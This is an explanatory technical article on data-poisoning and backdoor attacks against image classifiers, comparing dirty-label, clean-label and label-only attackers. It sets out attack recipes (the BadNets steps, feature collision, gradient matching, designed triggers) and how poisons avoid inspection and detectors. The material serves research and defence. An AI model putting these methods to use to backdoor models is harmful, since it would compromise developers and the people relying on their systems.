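# Label control in data poisoning: what an attacker gains by choosing training labels and loses without them

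## What does it mean for a data poisoner to control labels?

In a data poisoning attack, an attacker gets corrupted examples into a machine-learning model's training data. A developer unknowingly trains the model on them, and it then misbehaves in a way that suits the attacker. Most training examples consist of an input, such as a photograph, and a label, the answer that goes with it. Some attackers can control both, while others can control only one and have to use quite different attacks.

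### Examples, labels and training

In supervised learning, the setting of most research on poisoning, a developer collects a training set of $n$ pairs $(x_i, y_i)$. The input $x$ might be a small colour photograph and the label $y$ one of ten class names, with "truck" and "deer" among them. The model is a function $f_\theta$ with adjustable parameters $\theta$, and training is a search for the parameters that bring its answers closest to the labels. Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019), in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, treat the search as one for the lowest average loss over the training set,

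$$\min_{\theta}\; \frac{\mathcal{L}(x_1, y_1, \theta) + \dots + \mathcal{L}(x_n, y_n, \theta)}{n},$$

where the loss $\mathcal{L}$ is a number that grows as the model's answer to $x_i$ gets worse by the standard of $y_i$. Nothing in the formula refers to what the photograph really shows. If the label on a photograph of a truck reads "deer", training pushes the model towards answering "deer" for that photograph. So an attacker who writes labels can dictate answers directly, while an attacker who writes only inputs has to work with answers that somebody else supplied.

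In their survey of the field, *Wild Patterns Reloaded*, Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022) sort poisoning attacks by the attacker's goal. An indiscriminate attack makes the model worse at everything. A targeted attack makes it wrong about inputs the attacker picked in advance. A backdoor attack plants a hidden behaviour that the model shows only when the input contains a certain pattern, called the trigger.

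Label control is almost enough for a targeted attack. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018) point out in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* that attackers can add the photograph they want misclassified to the training set with a wrong label, and the model will memorise it. A backdoor is harder because the trigger has to work on photographs that neither the attacker nor the model has seen. Most of the argument about how much label control helps an attacker concerns backdoors.

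### How to score a backdoor

The trigger may be a small patch in the corner of the picture or faint noise spread across all of it. The target class is the class the attacker wants the model to assign to inputs with the trigger. For example, if the attacker wants the model to classify trucks with a corner patch as "deer", the patch is the trigger and "deer" is the target class.

Two numbers describe the result. Clean accuracy is the model's accuracy on ordinary test inputs without a trigger, and the attacker wants it to stay high, since a developer who sees a drop may throw the model away. The attack success rate is the share of triggered test inputs from other classes that the model assigns to the target class. If $T(x)$ stands for the input $x$ with the trigger added, Turner and colleagues' formula is

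$$\Pr_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\, f_\theta(T(x)) = y_{\text{target}} \;\middle|\; y \neq y_{\text{target}} \,\right],$$

with $\mathcal{D}$ the distribution from which the data come. The condition after the bar leaves out pictures that belong to the target class anyway. Without it, an accurate and perfectly harmless ten-class model would score around 10%, just for recognising deer as deer with a patch on them.

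Published success figures do not always cover the same test images. Some attackers want the model to classify only trucks as deer, while others want it to classify every image as deer. In *Label Poisoning is All You Need*, Jha, Hayase and Oh (2023) account for this by measuring success, which they call poison test accuracy, on a stated subset of the test images.

The third quantity is how much data the attacker has to poison. The poisoning rate expresses this as a share of the whole training set. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Checkerboard*, report an attack that reaches a success rate of up to 95.72% with 20 poisoned pictures in CIFAR-10, a standard set of 50,000 training photographs in ten equal classes. The poisoning rate is 0.04%, but all 20 pictures are in the target class, where they make up 0.4%. The choice of denominator can therefore make a rate look alarmingly high or trivially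 low. Saha, Subramanya and Pirsiavash (2020), in *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks*, added 100 poisoned images to a target class of 800 and gave the rate as about 12.5% of the target data. Their training set had a second class of 800, so the poison made up roughly 6% of the whole.

An attack's strength depends on its success rate, the model's clean accuracy, and the number of examples the attacker corrupts. Jha and colleagues plot this relationship as a curve. As the attacker corrupts more examples, success usually rises and clean accuracy usually falls, and a stronger attack keeps both high. A claim that an attacker "loses strength" without labels may therefore mean that the attack succeeds less often, lowers clean accuracy more, or requires more corrupted examples.

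### Four attackers

An attacker may be able to write the input of a training example, its label, both or neither.

| What the attacker can write | Attack family | What goes into the training set |
|---|---|---|
| Input and label | Dirty-label attack | A truck with a corner patch, labelled "deer" |
| Input only | Clean-label attack | A deer that the attacker has altered, correctly labelled "deer" |
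| Label only | Label-only attack | An untouched truck, labelled "deer" |
| Neither | No data poisoning | Nothing from the attacker |

In the classic case, the attacker pastes a patch onto some photographs of trucks and changes their labels to "deer". The model learns to associate the patch with "deer", so it classifies new trucks with the patch as deer too. Anyone who looks at a poisoned example can see that the label is wrong.

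An attacker who can't control labels has to start from a real deer. The simplest approach is to paste the patch onto the deer, but the model can already predict the label from the animal, so learning the patch would barely improve its predictions. More elaborate attacks therefore change the deer in other ways as well. The hidden-trigger attack by Saha and colleagues leaves the patch out of the training data entirely. It alters a picture from the target class by at most 16 of 255 brightness levels per pixel, so that the picture still looks like a deer to a person but the network's internal representation of it resembles that of a patched truck. The attacker first shows the patch when using the backdoor.

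The label-only attacker leaves every photograph as the developer collected it and replaces some correct labels with wrong ones, which is called label flipping. Here too, no training picture contains the trigger. Label flipping is an old idea in attacks without a trigger, and Cinà and colleagues trace it to work on support vector machines, an early kind of classifier. *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* (2025) still studies an attacker who flips labels so that the trained model gives a chosen answer on one chosen test point. For backdoors, however, Jha and colleagues note a general belief that the attacker must control both images and labels, and they set out to test whether control of labels alone is enough.

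An attacker who can write neither the inputs nor the labels in the training data is not a data poisoner, but can still attack in other ways, such as tampering with the training code or giving the finished model doctored inputs.

The same grid has an exact form. Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming*, let the attacker modify up to $n$ training examples, and for each modified pair $(\tilde{x}, \tilde{y})$ they require

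$$\|x - \tilde{x}\|_p \le \epsilon, \qquad \|y - \tilde{y}\|_q \le \nu.$$

Here $\epsilon$ limits how far the input may move and $\nu$ how far the label may move. The subscripts $p$ and $q$ indicate how the distance is measured. Setting $\nu = 0$ gives a clean-label attack, setting $\epsilon = 0$ gives label flipping, and setting both above zero allows dirty-label poisoning. In classification, a label either changes or stays the same. In regression, where the model predicts a quantity, the label can change by a limited amount. For example, an attacker may be able to change a sensor reading by at most 2%. *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* (2026) describes the same three types of attack for regression, calling them label manipulation, feature manipulation and data manipulation.

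The formula doesn't guarantee that an unchanged label is still correct. With $\nu = 0$ and a large $\epsilon$, an attacker could alter the image of the deer until it looked like a truck, and the unchanged label would then be wrong. Turner and colleagues show this effect with images that go from slightly disturbed to visibly incorrect as they raise the limit on input changes. A clean-label attack in the usual sense, where every example looks correctly labelled to a human, therefore needs a tight limit on input changes as well as a zero limit on label changes.

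### Where NIST puts labels

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a reference vocabulary for attacks on machine learning. In the edition of March 2025, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, list six capabilities that an attacker of a predictive model might have:

- control of training data
- control of the model
- control of test data
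- "label limit"
- control of source code
- query access, meaning the ability to send the model inputs and see its answers

The glossary defines "label limit" as a capability with which the attacker "does not control the labels of training samples", so the term oddly names something the attacker lacks. Clean-label poisoning assumes a label limit, while regular poisoning assumes that the attacker controls the labels too. Vassilev and colleagues give malware detection as a natural case of label limit. Attackers can submit their own files to a threat-intelligence platform, but antivirus signatures or some other outside process determines whether each file is labeled malicious.

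In this scheme, the attacker can always write inputs and may or may not also control labels. There is a limit on label control but none on input control, so an attacker who can relabel photographs of trucks but cannot alter the photographs has no clear place. The glossary defines label flipping as an attack by someone restricted to changing training labels, but the main text describes an attacker who generates training examples with incorrect or altered labels, which suggests access to inputs. The index of attack types has entries for clean-label poisoning and clean-label backdoors, but none for label flipping. Vassilev and colleagues also describe a backdoor attacker as adding the trigger to both the poisoned samples and the test samples, which a label-only attacker cannot do.

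This gap matters little to someone worried about malware feeds, but more to a company that takes its own photographs and pays strangers to label them. Other classifications allow for that case. Cinà and colleagues, whose framework Vassilev and colleagues name as their inspiration, define both label-flip and clean-label attacks. *FRAME* (2025), a method for assessing the risk of such attacks, lists access to labels and manipulation of training data in separate columns.

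NIST's separate list for generative models, in the same 2025 edition, has four capabilities and does not mention labels. NIST (2026), a new draft released in November under the same title, focuses on agentic systems and is open for comment until December 18.

### Unable or unwilling

Poisoned examples can have correct labels either because the attacker cannot change the labels or because the attacker could but prefers not to, since a wrong label might reveal the attack.

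The literature often conflates whether an attacker can assign labels with whether the labels look correct. Shafahi and colleagues defined their "clean-label" attacks by who does the labelling. A certified authority labels the poisoned examples, whereas in earlier attacks the attacker labelled them. In the same paper, they also recommend the attack because its examples look correctly labelled to an expert and are hard to detect.

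Turner and colleagues' attacker can inject a limited number of arbitrary input-label pairs but chooses to keep the labels plausible so that they survive human inspection. To check that inspection was a reasonable worry, they trained a classifier on 1,024 clean images and used it to rank a training set of 50,000 images, 100 of them dirty-label poison, by how badly each label fitted its image. About 20 of the poisoned images were among the 300 or so worst fits, so a person who inspected well under 1% of the data would have seen a fifth of the poison, much of it blatantly mislabelled. *SAGE* (2026), on cleaning poisoned training data, gives the same rationale for clean-label attacks, which survive inspections that would immediately expose a flipped label. Yang and colleagues also list correct labels under stealth, as one of the attacker's goals rather than a limit on what the attacker can do.

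The unable attacker has to get the desired label from whatever process assigns it. If that process is an antivirus engine, how the file would look to a person may not matter. The unwilling attacker has to satisfy whoever might check. If nobody checks, this attacker can go back to using wrong labels, or use a few where they are most effective, which the unable attacker cannot do.

Saha and colleagues observe that a victim can find and remove mislabelled poison by annotating the data by hand after downloading it. If a developer relabels all the data this way, an attacker who could choose the labels has no advantage over one who couldn't.

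An attacker who cannot set labels can still influence them by choosing the inputs, but cannot get a label that contradicts the input. Someone who uploads a photograph of a deer can be fairly sure that an annotator will label it a deer. In Shafahi and colleagues' example, a retailer who wants to corrupt a company's spam filter only has to send emails to the company's staff, and can choose what those emails look like.

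Vassilev and colleagues summarize the usual view that clean-label backdoor attacks typically need more poisoned examples but assume a more realistic attacker. This leaves open how many more examples they need and for which datasets the assumption is more realistic. An attacker who could change labels but chooses not to accepts a weaker attack to lower the chance of getting caught. An attacker who cannot change labels is limited to what clean-label attacks can achieve, and that limit determines whether a developer who guards the labels but takes inputs from anyone has gained much protection. A label-only attacker faces the reverse situation, where the developer guards the inputs but lets others supply the labels.

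## Why does a wrong label make a backdoor easier to learn?

The first backdoor attacks on neural networks used wrong labels, and the recipe has barely changed since. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, devised it for the case of a customer who pays somebody else to train a model. The attacker is the trainer, who can interfere with anything as long as the finished model passes the customer's accuracy check. Gu and colleagues worked mainly through the training data:

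1. Pick some training images at random from classes other than the target class.
2. Copy each one and add the trigger to the copy.
3. Label every copy with the target class.
4. Add the copies to the training set and train the model.

Gu and colleagues tried this on MNIST, a set of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. The trigger was a single bright pixel in the corner, and they ran all 90 attacks that make a model read one digit as another. Even in the worst of the 90, the trigger failed on only 0.09% of test images, and the error on clean digits rose by at most 0.17 percentage points. They also attacked a traffic-sign detector, where a yellow square the size of a Post-it note caused about 90% of stop signs to be labelled as speed-limit signs. When they stuck a real Post-it on a stop sign near their office, the detector labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

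Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, studied an attacker who doesn't control training, knows neither the model nor the rest of the training set, and can only add a few examples. Their scenario is a corrupt insider at a company whose staff collect and label face photographs. The insider, who has full label control, pastes purple sunglasses onto some faces and labels them all with the name of the person to be impersonated. With 57 such pictures in a dataset of about 600,000, the model misidentified more than 90% of test faces wearing the sunglasses as that person.

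### A model with two features

Logistic regression, one of the simplest classifiers, is enough to show what the wrong label contributes. Suppose the model only has to tell deer from trucks, and "deer" is the target class. It receives two numbers for each photograph. The content feature $c$ is $+1$ for a deer and $-1$ for a truck, and the trigger feature $t$ is 1 if the photograph has the patch and 0 if it doesn't. The model's probability for "deer" is

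$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w_c c + w_t t)}},$$

where $w_c$ and $w_t$ are the weights that training adjusts. Let $y = 1$ if the label reads "deer" and $y = 0$ if it reads "truck". With the usual loss for this model, $-y\log p - (1-y)\log(1-p)$, each example pushes the trigger weight in proportion to

$$-\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial w_t} = (y - p)\,t.$$

A photograph without the patch has $t = 0$ and does not change $w_t$, so even thousands of clean photographs don't keep the trigger weight from growing. A photograph with the patch changes $w_t$ in proportion to $y - p$, the label minus the model's output.

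Suppose the model has already learned the content, with $w_c = 3.89$ and $w_t = 0$. It assigns the label "deer" a probability of 0.98 for deer images and 0.02 for truck images. A patched deer with its correct label produces a gradient of magnitude $1 - 0.98 = 0.02$ on the trigger weight. A patched truck labeled "deer" produces one of $1 - 0.02 = 0.98$, which is 49 times as large. This ratio grows as the model gets better at classifying clean images. If the probabilities were 0.999 for deer and 0.001 for trucks, the ratio would be 999.

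The backdoor works only once the trigger can overrule the content. For a patched truck to come out as "deer", $w_t$ has to exceed $w_c$, so it must climb from 0 to 3.89. The pull changes along the way:

| Patched training example | Pull when $w_t = 0$ | Pull when $w_t = 3.89$ |
|---|---|---|
| Deer, labelled "deer" | 0.02 | 0.0004 |
| Truck, labelled "deer" | 0.98 | 0.50 |

By the time the trigger weight is large enough to matter, the correctly labelled deer contributes almost no gradient, while the mislabelled truck still contributes half its maximum. If $w_c$ stays fixed and training takes very small steps, raising the trigger weight from zero to $w_c$ takes $w_c + e^{w_c}(e^{w_c} - 1)$, or about 2,356 units of training, with the correct label. With the wrong label, it takes $w_c + e^{-w_c}(e^{w_c} - 1)$, or about 4.9 units. The correct label therefore requires roughly 480 times as much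 training.

Turner and colleagues make the same point about neural networks in general. With the usual loss functions, gradient descent gives more weight to inputs the model gets wrong, so an example that is hard to classify has a large influence on the trained model.

### What the toy leaves out

The factor of 49 depends on the model learning the content first. At the start of training, $p$ is 0.5 for every photograph, so a patched deer changes the trigger weight as much as a patched truck does. Real networks don't reliably learn content first. *Anti-Backdoor Learning* (Li, Koren and colleagues, 2021) found that networks fit triggered examples faster than clean ones, including the triggered examples in clean-label attacks. The calculation also simplifies by holding the content weight $w_c$ fixed. A mislabelled truck lowers that weight, though at a low poisoning rate the clean trucks and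 deer easily outweigh its effect.

In the toy example, the model receives a measurement of the patch as an input, but a neural network has to learn to detect the patch itself. Gu and colleagues found that some first-layer filters in their digit classifier responded specifically to the trigger. They found no such filters in their traffic-sign model, but groups of neurons in its last convolutional layer were active only when the trigger was present.

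A network can also combine trigger and content in ways that a weighted sum cannot. In one attack, Gu and colleagues relabelled every triggered digit as the next digit up, so the label depended on both the digit and the trigger. The network gave the new label more than 99% of the time. In the toy model, the patch adds the same amount to any image's score, so it can't both turn deer into trucks and turn trucks into deer.

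The toy model also treats the patch as either present or absent, when an attacker can make it fainter or bolder. *When Stronger Triggers Backfire* (Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues, 2026) studies logistic regression and related models on data with thousands of dimensions, where the attacker adds a trigger of strength $\alpha$ to some training examples and flips their labels. With the trigger's strength fixed at test time, as it would be for a sticker of limited size, attack success peaks at some finite $\alpha$ and then falls, so a bolder training trigger can weaken the backdoor.

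The factor $(y - p)$ explains why. To bring a mislabelled truck up to $p = 0.98$, the toy model needs $w_t \alpha = 7.8$. With $\alpha = 1$ that takes a trigger weight of 7.8, but with $\alpha = 10$ the pull fades once the weight reaches 0.78. If the attacker can only show a trigger of strength 1 at test time, a weight of 0.78 is far below the 3.89 needed to flip a truck's classification. A wrong label helps the attacker while the model still fits the example poorly, and a very strong trigger ends that period too soon. Flynn and colleagues saw the same peak when they trained ResNet-18, a standard image network, on two classes of CIFAR-10. Their proofs assume, as the toy does, that the trigger has almost nothing in common with the difference between the classes, which they argue is normal for a small patch.

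Whether a model learns the backdoor also depends on the training settings. *Backdoor Learning Curves* (2021) reports a range of settings in which models are accurate on clean data and still resist the backdoor, so the attack isn't guaranteed to succeed even when the poisoned examples strongly influence training.

### The same attack with correct labels

Turner and colleagues made the comparison directly on CIFAR-10. They first reproduced Gu and colleagues' attack, using a small black-and-white pattern in the corner of the image as the trigger. About 75 mislabelled images, 0.15% of the training set, were enough to make the attack very successful.

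They then applied the same attack only to images that already belonged to the target class, so that every label was correct. The attack was ineffective with fewer than 300 poisoned images. With 1,250, which is a quarter of the target class and nearly 17 times as many images as in the dirty-label attack, the success rate passed 50% for only one of the ten possible target classes.

Turner and colleagues argue that the model doesn't need the patch to recognise the deer, and researchers working on other kinds of data agree. *Strategic Sample Selection for Improved Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in Text Classification* (2025) gives the example of a harmless tweet poisoned under the target label "no hate speech", whose words already fit the label without a trigger. Xing, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *A clean-label graph backdoor attack method in node classification task*, make the argument for networks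 of linked records, where a small trigger competes with stronger original features.

Correct labels create a further difficulty, separate from the size of the pull. When all the poison is correctly labelled, the patch and the animal always indicate the same class, so the model never sees a training example in which they disagree. At test time, the attacker needs the model to follow the patch even when it sits on a truck. A dirty-label example trains the model for this kind of conflict because its label matches the patch instead of the object in the image.

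An experiment by Turner and colleagues suggests that both difficulties are real. They added random noise to correctly labelled poison images before applying the trigger. A little noise made the attack work better, as expected if the only problem were that the images were too easy to classify, but a lot of noise made it worse. They argue that heavy noise wipes out the image content, so the model learns to rely on the patch only when no other features are available, and this weak association fails when the patch appears on a clear picture of a truck. The modifications that do work make the deer harder to classify but keep some image content for the patch to override.

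### Strong enough to notice

Peng, Xiong and colleagues (2022), in *Label-Smoothed Backdoor Attack*, explain the strength of dirty-label backdoors by comparing each poisoned image with its original. A truck with a patch looks nearly identical to the same truck without one, but their labels differ. Only the patch distinguishes the two images, so the model learns to rely on it heavily. In Gu and colleagues' recipe, the original stays in the training set beside the altered copy, which makes the contrast as sharp as possible. Other versions of the attack replace the original, but the many other trucks in the training set still provide a contrast. Adding a patch to a correctly labelled deer creates no such contrast, because deer with and without the patch have the same label.

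Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, give a way to measure this strength. Let $g(k)$ be the model's average margin in favour of the training label on images that contain a given feature, when exactly $k$ training images contain it. The strength of the feature is

$$s(k) = g(k+1) - g(k),$$

the difference that one more such image makes. They put a red square on 1% of the CIFAR-10 training images, changed the labels, and trained 100,000 models on random halves of the data. The margin on images with the square rose steadily as the number of poisoned examples grew, while the margin on clean images didn't move.

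Khaddaj and colleagues argue that any successful backdoor must be strong in this sense. Without poison, the model rarely gives the attacker's answer, and with all the poison it nearly always does, so at some point in between, adding poisoned examples must make a large difference. In one dirty-label attack with 5% poison, however, the measured strength was close to zero, because the model had already learned the backdoor from half of the poison and the other half added almost nothing. When they trained on smaller random subsets, the strength became measurable again.

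A feature that strongly predicts the label leaves traces in the model. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, looked at all the training images with one label, some correctly labelled and some mislabelled poison. They could separate the two groups in the network's internal representation, by finding the direction in which the images varied most, but not by their raw pixels. Adding patched aeroplanes to the images labelled "bird" raised the main measure of that variation from 1,194 to 1,613. Their explanation is that the trigger alone predicts the label very well, so training amplifies its signal, which sets the poisoned images apart.

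Overconfidence is another trace. Peng and colleagues found that models with ordinary dirty-label backdoors gave the target class a probability close to 100% whenever the trigger was present. STRIP, a detector that alters an input and checks whether the model's prediction stays unusually stable, caught every triggered image in their tests on MNIST with a corner pattern. On CIFAR-10 it missed 97% of them, because the model's predictions were also very stable on quite a few clean images. A strong backdoor is easier to detect this way only if predictions on clean images are less stable.

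*Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* (2025) compares two versions of one attack on CIFAR-10. The dirty-label version had a higher success rate than the clean-label version but was less resistant to defences. The attacker in this attack also has access to the training process, so the comparison may not apply to an attacker who can only supply data.

These detectors mostly respond to the strength of the trigger rather than to the wrong labels themselves. Huang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Defense via Decoupling the Training Process*, mapped the internal representations of networks trained on poisoned CIFAR-10 images. Under ordinary training, the poisoned images formed a separate cluster in both a dirty-label attack and the clean-label attack of Turner and colleagues. When the network learned its representation without labels, the poisoned images lay close to other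 images of their true class. The labels probably account for much of this change, but perhaps not all of it, because the label-free method also distorts images heavily during training, which damages the trigger.

Khaddaj and colleagues tested four clean-label and four dirty-label attacks. Their estimate of trigger strength ranked a poisoned image above a clean one at least 97% of the time for every clean-label attack, about as often as for the dirty-label attacks.

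## How do attacks that keep correct labels still succeed?

Clean-label attackers have found several ways to do better than pasting a patch onto correctly labelled deer. Some make the deer hard to recognise. Others alter the deer to imitate a truck's features or gradients, so that it affects training much as a mislabelled truck would. A newer approach replaces the arbitrary patch with a trigger designed to be easy for networks to learn. All of these attackers make up for their lack of control over labels with knowledge of the victim's model and data, computing time, or a well-designed trigger. Early attacks were demanding in at least one of these respects, while recent ones require very little.

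### Making the content hard to learn

Turner and colleagues alter the deer before adding the patch. Their first method uses a generative adversarial network (GAN), which turns a short list of numbers, called a latent vector, into a picture. The attacker searches for the latent vectors $z_1$ and $z_2$ whose pictures come closest to the deer and to an image from another class, say a horse, and then generates a blend:

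$$x = G\big((1-\tau)\,z_1 + \tau\, z_2\big).$$

The GAN approximately reproduces the deer at $\tau = 0$ and the horse at $\tau = 1$. Turner and colleagues stopped at $\tau = 0.2$, where every picture they inspected still matched its label.

The second method starts from a model that the attacker has already trained, with parameters $\theta$, and looks for the small change that raises its loss the most:

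$$x_{\text{adv}} = \arg\max_{\|x' - x\|_p \le \varepsilon} \mathcal{L}(x', y, \theta).$$

$x_{\text{adv}}$ is the image within a distance $\varepsilon$ of the original deer that is hardest for the model to classify as a deer. Attackers normally use such perturbations to fool a trained model. Here the perturbation makes the image hard to classify during training, so the patch becomes an easier way for the model to predict the correct label.

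The perturbations worked better than the GAN blends, and the two-feature model from the previous section may explain why. If an alteration removes the content, so that $c = 0$, the pull on the trigger weight starts at 0.50 but falls to 0.02 by the time the weight reaches 3.89, where the patch begins to outweigh the truck content. If the alteration instead makes the content register as a truck, so that $c = -1$, the pull starts at 0.98 and is still 0.50 at that weight, exactly as for a patched truck labeled "deer". Turner and colleagues similarly explain that blended pictures tend to be blurry, which causes the same problem as heavy noise, whereas a perturbation adds features of a wrong class that the patch has to outweigh.

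Turner and colleagues also found that poisoned images had training losses as low as or lower than those of clean images. The same images without the patch kept a high loss throughout training, so the model was classifying them by the patch. When every image in the target class, deer, was poisoned, the model misclassified the whole class at test time because ordinary deer images have no patch.

This attack redirects images of every class and works on networks trained from scratch, meaning from random weights. Its weakness is that the patch is visible in the training images. Turner and colleagues made it fainter by shifting the brightness of the affected pixels by only 16 of 255 levels, then used the full-strength patch at test time. Data augmentation, the random cropping and flipping that developers apply to training images, made a patch in one corner essentially useless, but patches in all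 four corners still worked.

The attacker in the main experiments knows the victim's architecture and training procedure and has access to the same kind of data. Turner and colleagues also tried a weaker attacker, who computed the perturbations on a different architecture trained on a related dataset. This attack was somewhat less effective but still clearly outperformed plain patching.

### Feature collision

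The last layer of an image classifier is usually a simple linear rule applied to a list of features $f(x)$ that the earlier layers compute. Shafahi and colleagues exploit the gap between what those features register and what a person sees. They pick a test photograph $t$ that they want the model to misclassify and an ordinary photograph $b$ from the class they want it assigned to, and compute

$$p = \arg\min_{x}\; \|f(x) - f(t)\|_2^2 + \beta\, \|x - b\|_2^2.$$

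The first term moves the poisoned picture $p$ towards $t$ in feature space. The second keeps its pixels close to $b$, so that a human labeller gives it the label of $b$. $\beta$ sets the balance between the two terms. The attack has no trigger and affects only the one test photograph.

The attack works best against transfer learning, where a developer takes someone else's trained network, freezes every layer but the last, and trains that one on new data. Since the features cannot change, the last layer has to move its decision boundary to put $p$ on the side that matches its label, and this puts $t$ on that side too. In a task with dogs and fish, a single poisoned picture was enough, and it rotated the boundary by 23 degrees on average. The task favoured the attacker because the last layer had 2,048 weights and only 1,801 training examples, so it could have fit almost any labels.

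Shafahi and colleagues found that when the developer trains all the layers, the network can adjust its early layers until the features of $p$ move back among those of its own class, while $t$ stays where it was. The poison depends on flaws in the early layers, and training on the poison repairs them. To prevent this, they made 50 poisoned pictures from 50 different photographs and laid a copy of $t$ over each at up to 30% opacity. The network could no longer separate all of them from $t$, so $t$ moved along with them. The network still began with pretrained weights, so it was not trained from scratch.

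Saha and colleagues turned the collision into a backdoor by replacing $t$ with a patched image $\tilde{s}$ from a source class, such as a truck. The poisoned picture $z$ has to stay close to a real deer $d$:

$$\min_{z}\; \|f(z) - f(\tilde{s})\|_2^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|z - d\|_\infty < \epsilon.$$

Solving this for one truck and one patch position might give a backdoor that works only for that truck and position. So at every step, Saha and colleagues draw a fresh set of trucks and paste the patch at random places. They then pair each truck with the poisoned picture closest to it in feature space and move the pair slightly closer together. Each poisoned picture gets a different truck, so the pictures don't all cluster around a few trucks. Making 100 poisoned pictures took about five minutes on one graphics card.

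The trigger therefore never appears in the training data, but it redirects only inputs from the source class. The attacker also has to know the network that the developer will build on. Zhu (2019), in *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets*, pointed out that researchers had until then demonstrated clean-label poisoning only with complete knowledge of the victim's model, and set out to craft poison for unknown models. Training from scratch remained the harder obstacle. Souri, Fowl and colleagues (2021), in *Sleeper Agent*, describe the hidden-trigger attack as ineffective when the victim trains from scratch, as one would expect if training repairs the features that the poison exploits.

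### Matching gradients

An attacker who faces training from scratch has no fixed features to aim at, because the poison itself helps to shape them. The attacker's problem then contains the developer's problem inside it. If $\Delta_i$ is the change to training picture $i$, and $x^t$ is a test picture that should receive the wrong label $y^{\text{adv}}$, the attacker wants to solve

$$\min_{\Delta}\; \mathcal{L}\big(F(x^t, \theta(\Delta)), y^{\text{adv}}\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \theta(\Delta) \in \arg\min_\theta \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathcal{L}\big(F(x_i + \Delta_i, \theta), y_i\big).$$

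The attacker may change only a few pictures, each by a small amount. Finding the best changes directly would require differentiating through an entire training run, which is infeasible for a large network. *MetaPoison* (2020) approximated the solution by calculating the effect of the changes only a couple of training steps ahead, and was the first clean-label attack to succeed on deep networks trained from scratch. *Witches' Brew* (Geiping, Fowl and colleagues, 2020) puts the computation needed for that attack at about 8,900 epochs, or full passes through the training data.

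Geiping and colleagues found a much cheaper approximation. An attacker with label control could add $x^t$ to the training set with the label $y^{\text{adv}}$, and it would push the parameters along a certain gradient, $g_{\text{adv}}$. Without label control, the attacker can still alter correctly labelled pictures until their summed gradient, $g_{\text{poison}}$, points the same way. The quantity to minimise is one minus the cosine of the angle between the two:

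$$\mathcal{B} = 1 - \frac{\langle g_{\text{adv}},\, g_{\text{poison}} \rangle}{\|g_{\text{adv}}\|\, \|g_{\text{poison}}\|}.$$

When the developer takes a training step of size $\alpha$ along a gradient $g$, the attacker's loss, whose gradient is $g_{\text{adv}}$, changes by roughly $-\alpha \langle g_{\text{adv}}, g \rangle$. Ordinary training therefore lowers the attacker's loss as long as the two gradients point in broadly the same direction. Geiping and colleagues prove a more careful version, which requires steps that are small relative to the alignment. In practice $g$ also includes gradients from the clean examples, which may point the other way, and the alignment has to last while the parameters change. The attacker checks the alignment only at the parameters of one trained model, so the evidence that it persists through a whole training run is empirical.

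The gradient covers the parameters of every layer, so the attack doesn't depend on the early layers staying fixed. The attacker needs one pretrained model and roughly as much computation as a single epoch of training. In the basic version, the attacker knows the victim's architecture but not its starting weights, and doesn't need to know precisely what else is in the training set. Like the attack by Shafahi and colleagues, this one uses no trigger and targets one chosen picture.

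Souri and colleagues extended the method to backdoors. They replaced the single test picture with an average over source-class pictures $x$ carrying the patch $p$, all with the target label $y_t$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}} = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D}_s}\big[\mathcal{L}(F(x + p, \theta), y_t)\big].$$

For trucks and deer, this is the loss on the dirty-label examples of the classic attack. The attacker never submits them but computes their gradient and gets altered deer to reproduce it:

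1. Train a surrogate model, which stands in for the victim's, on clean data.
2. Choose the target-class pictures with the largest gradients on the surrogate.
3. Adjust their pixels, within a limit of 16 of 255 levels, to bring the gradients into line.
4. Retrain the surrogate on the poisoned data, return to step 3, and repeat several times.

Retraining matters because the victim's model will learn from poisoned data, while the original surrogate has seen only clean data. Souri and colleagues report that choosing the pictures and retraining the surrogate together improved success by more than 250%. The attack works on models trained from scratch and carries over to architectures that the attacker doesn't know. The attacker can use any patch, and the patch stays out of the training data. However, only the source class is vulnerable. *NARCISSUS* (Zeng, Pan and colleagues, 2022) observes that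 the formula seems general enough to cover every class, but that the procedure for solving it works with one pair of classes. It also objects that the surrogate needs training data from all the classes, which an outsider who contributes a few pictures may not have.

### Designing the trigger

Zeng and colleagues trace the cost of the earlier attacks to the arbitrary trigger. A coloured square has nothing to do with deer, so the attacker has to force the connection. Their own attack looks for a trigger $\delta$ that is already typical of the target class $t$:

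$$\delta^* = \arg\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \sum_{x \in D_t} \mathcal{L}\big(f_{\text{sur}}(x + \delta), t\big).$$

Here $D_t$ is a collection of target-class pictures and $f_{\text{sur}}$ is a surrogate model. The solution is the faint noise that, when added to every deer picture in the collection, maximizes the surrogate's confidence in the label "deer". Zeng and colleagues describe this noise as pointing towards the inside of the class. That direction depends mostly on how the deer pictures cluster and much less on the boundaries with trucks or horses, so the attacker can find it without any truck or horse pictures.

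Zeng and colleagues train the surrogate model on public pictures of the same general kind as the victim's data but with no classes in common, and then briefly on the target class. In their example, someone who contributes photographs of their own face to a recognition system doesn't know who else is in it, but can download plenty of other faces. The resulting trigger makes the victim's model assign pictures from any class to the target class, even when the victim trains the model from scratch. In the poisoned pictures, the trigger is noise that changes pixel values by at most 16 out of 255 levels. The attacker typically triples its strength at test time.

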